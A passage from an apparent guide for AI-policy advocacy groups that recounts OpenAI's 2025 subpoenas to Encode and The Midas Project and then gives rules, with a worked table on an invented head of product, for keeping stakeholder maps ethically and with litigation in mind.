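One recipient was Encode, which had three full-time staff and was campaigning for SB 53. It had also filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy served him at home as he sat down to dinner. *OpenAI #15*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces the nine requests. Most concerned possible links with Musk, Meta or a bid to buy OpenAI. Others asked for all of Encode's funding sources, everything it had about OpenAI's governance, and "all Documents and Communications concerning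 SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, learned of his subpoena on 19 August. Johnston said the request would in practice have given OpenAI a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Such a list would have been close to a stakeholder map of OpenAI's critics.

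Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas. He said Encode had sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called subpoenas a routine part of litigation and said that asking for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers on both sides then narrow. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and that the process server had phoned Calvin beforehand. Encode and the other groups denied ties to Musk or Meta.

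Kwon's argument supports some of the requests. A court may need to know whether a competitor is secretly paying for a group's campaign, just as an executive should know who is behind a message. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, but his argument doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's communications about a state bill unrelated to Musk's claims. It explains even less about the request to Johnston, who said that neither he nor his group was involved in the lawsuit. Kwon replied that The Midas Project had campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring.

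In late August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI from further discovery (the exchange of evidence before trial) into Musk's takeover offer and any role Meta had in it, saying that it had to wait, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). Calvin's lawyers objected to handing over private communications, and he says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the lawyers' exchanges were civil and that some of the questions remain unanswered.

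This doesn't show whether OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. Either way, the effect on a group with one or three employees could be severe, since responding takes money and time it would otherwise spend on its work. Calvin called it the most stressful period of his professional life.

Anyone keeping a stakeholder map should write every entry as if the company's lawyers might read it. US courts sometimes protect a group's private associations from disclosure, but a group can't count on that. Nor can the group delete its map once it expects to be involved in a lawsuit, because destroying relevant evidence can hurt it more than anything in the file. California's case against OpenAI makes this a practical concern for groups that have sent information to the state.

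### Rules for keeping a map

These rules would prevent most of the problems above:

- Use public sources wherever possible. If someone supplies information privately, record it only if they agree and had the right to share it.
- Keep only what helps with a specific decision. A group that wants a longer test of one model doesn't need a file on everyone at the company.
- Besides its source and date, give each entry a time for rechecking or deleting it. Suspend deletion if a lawsuit seems likely.
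- Let only the few people who use the map see it, and store the names of confidential sources elsewhere. Tell the people listed what the group holds about them where the law requires it.
- Never ask an insider to break a duty. If one is considering it, they need independent legal advice before they share anything.

Applied to an invented head of product, they would give these results:

| Draft entry | What to do with it |
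|---|---|
| Proposes launches, which the chief executive approves (safety framework, January 2026) | Keep |
| Probably listens to the head of security (joint talk, February 2026) | Keep, marked as a guess, and recheck by August |
| Told a former colleague in confidence that she might resign | Delete; it could cost her the job |
| Her brother donates to the group | Delete; he has no role in the decision |
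| Gives in more easily when she is tired | Delete; it is useful only for exploiting her |

The last rule in the list is the hardest to follow in conversation, because an employee may volunteer something secret before anyone asks. An advocate can begin by saying that they don't want confidential material. If the employee still offers a document, the advocate should decline to open it and suggest a lawyer who represents the employee, not the advocacy group. The group may benefit from a disclosure that ruins the employee.
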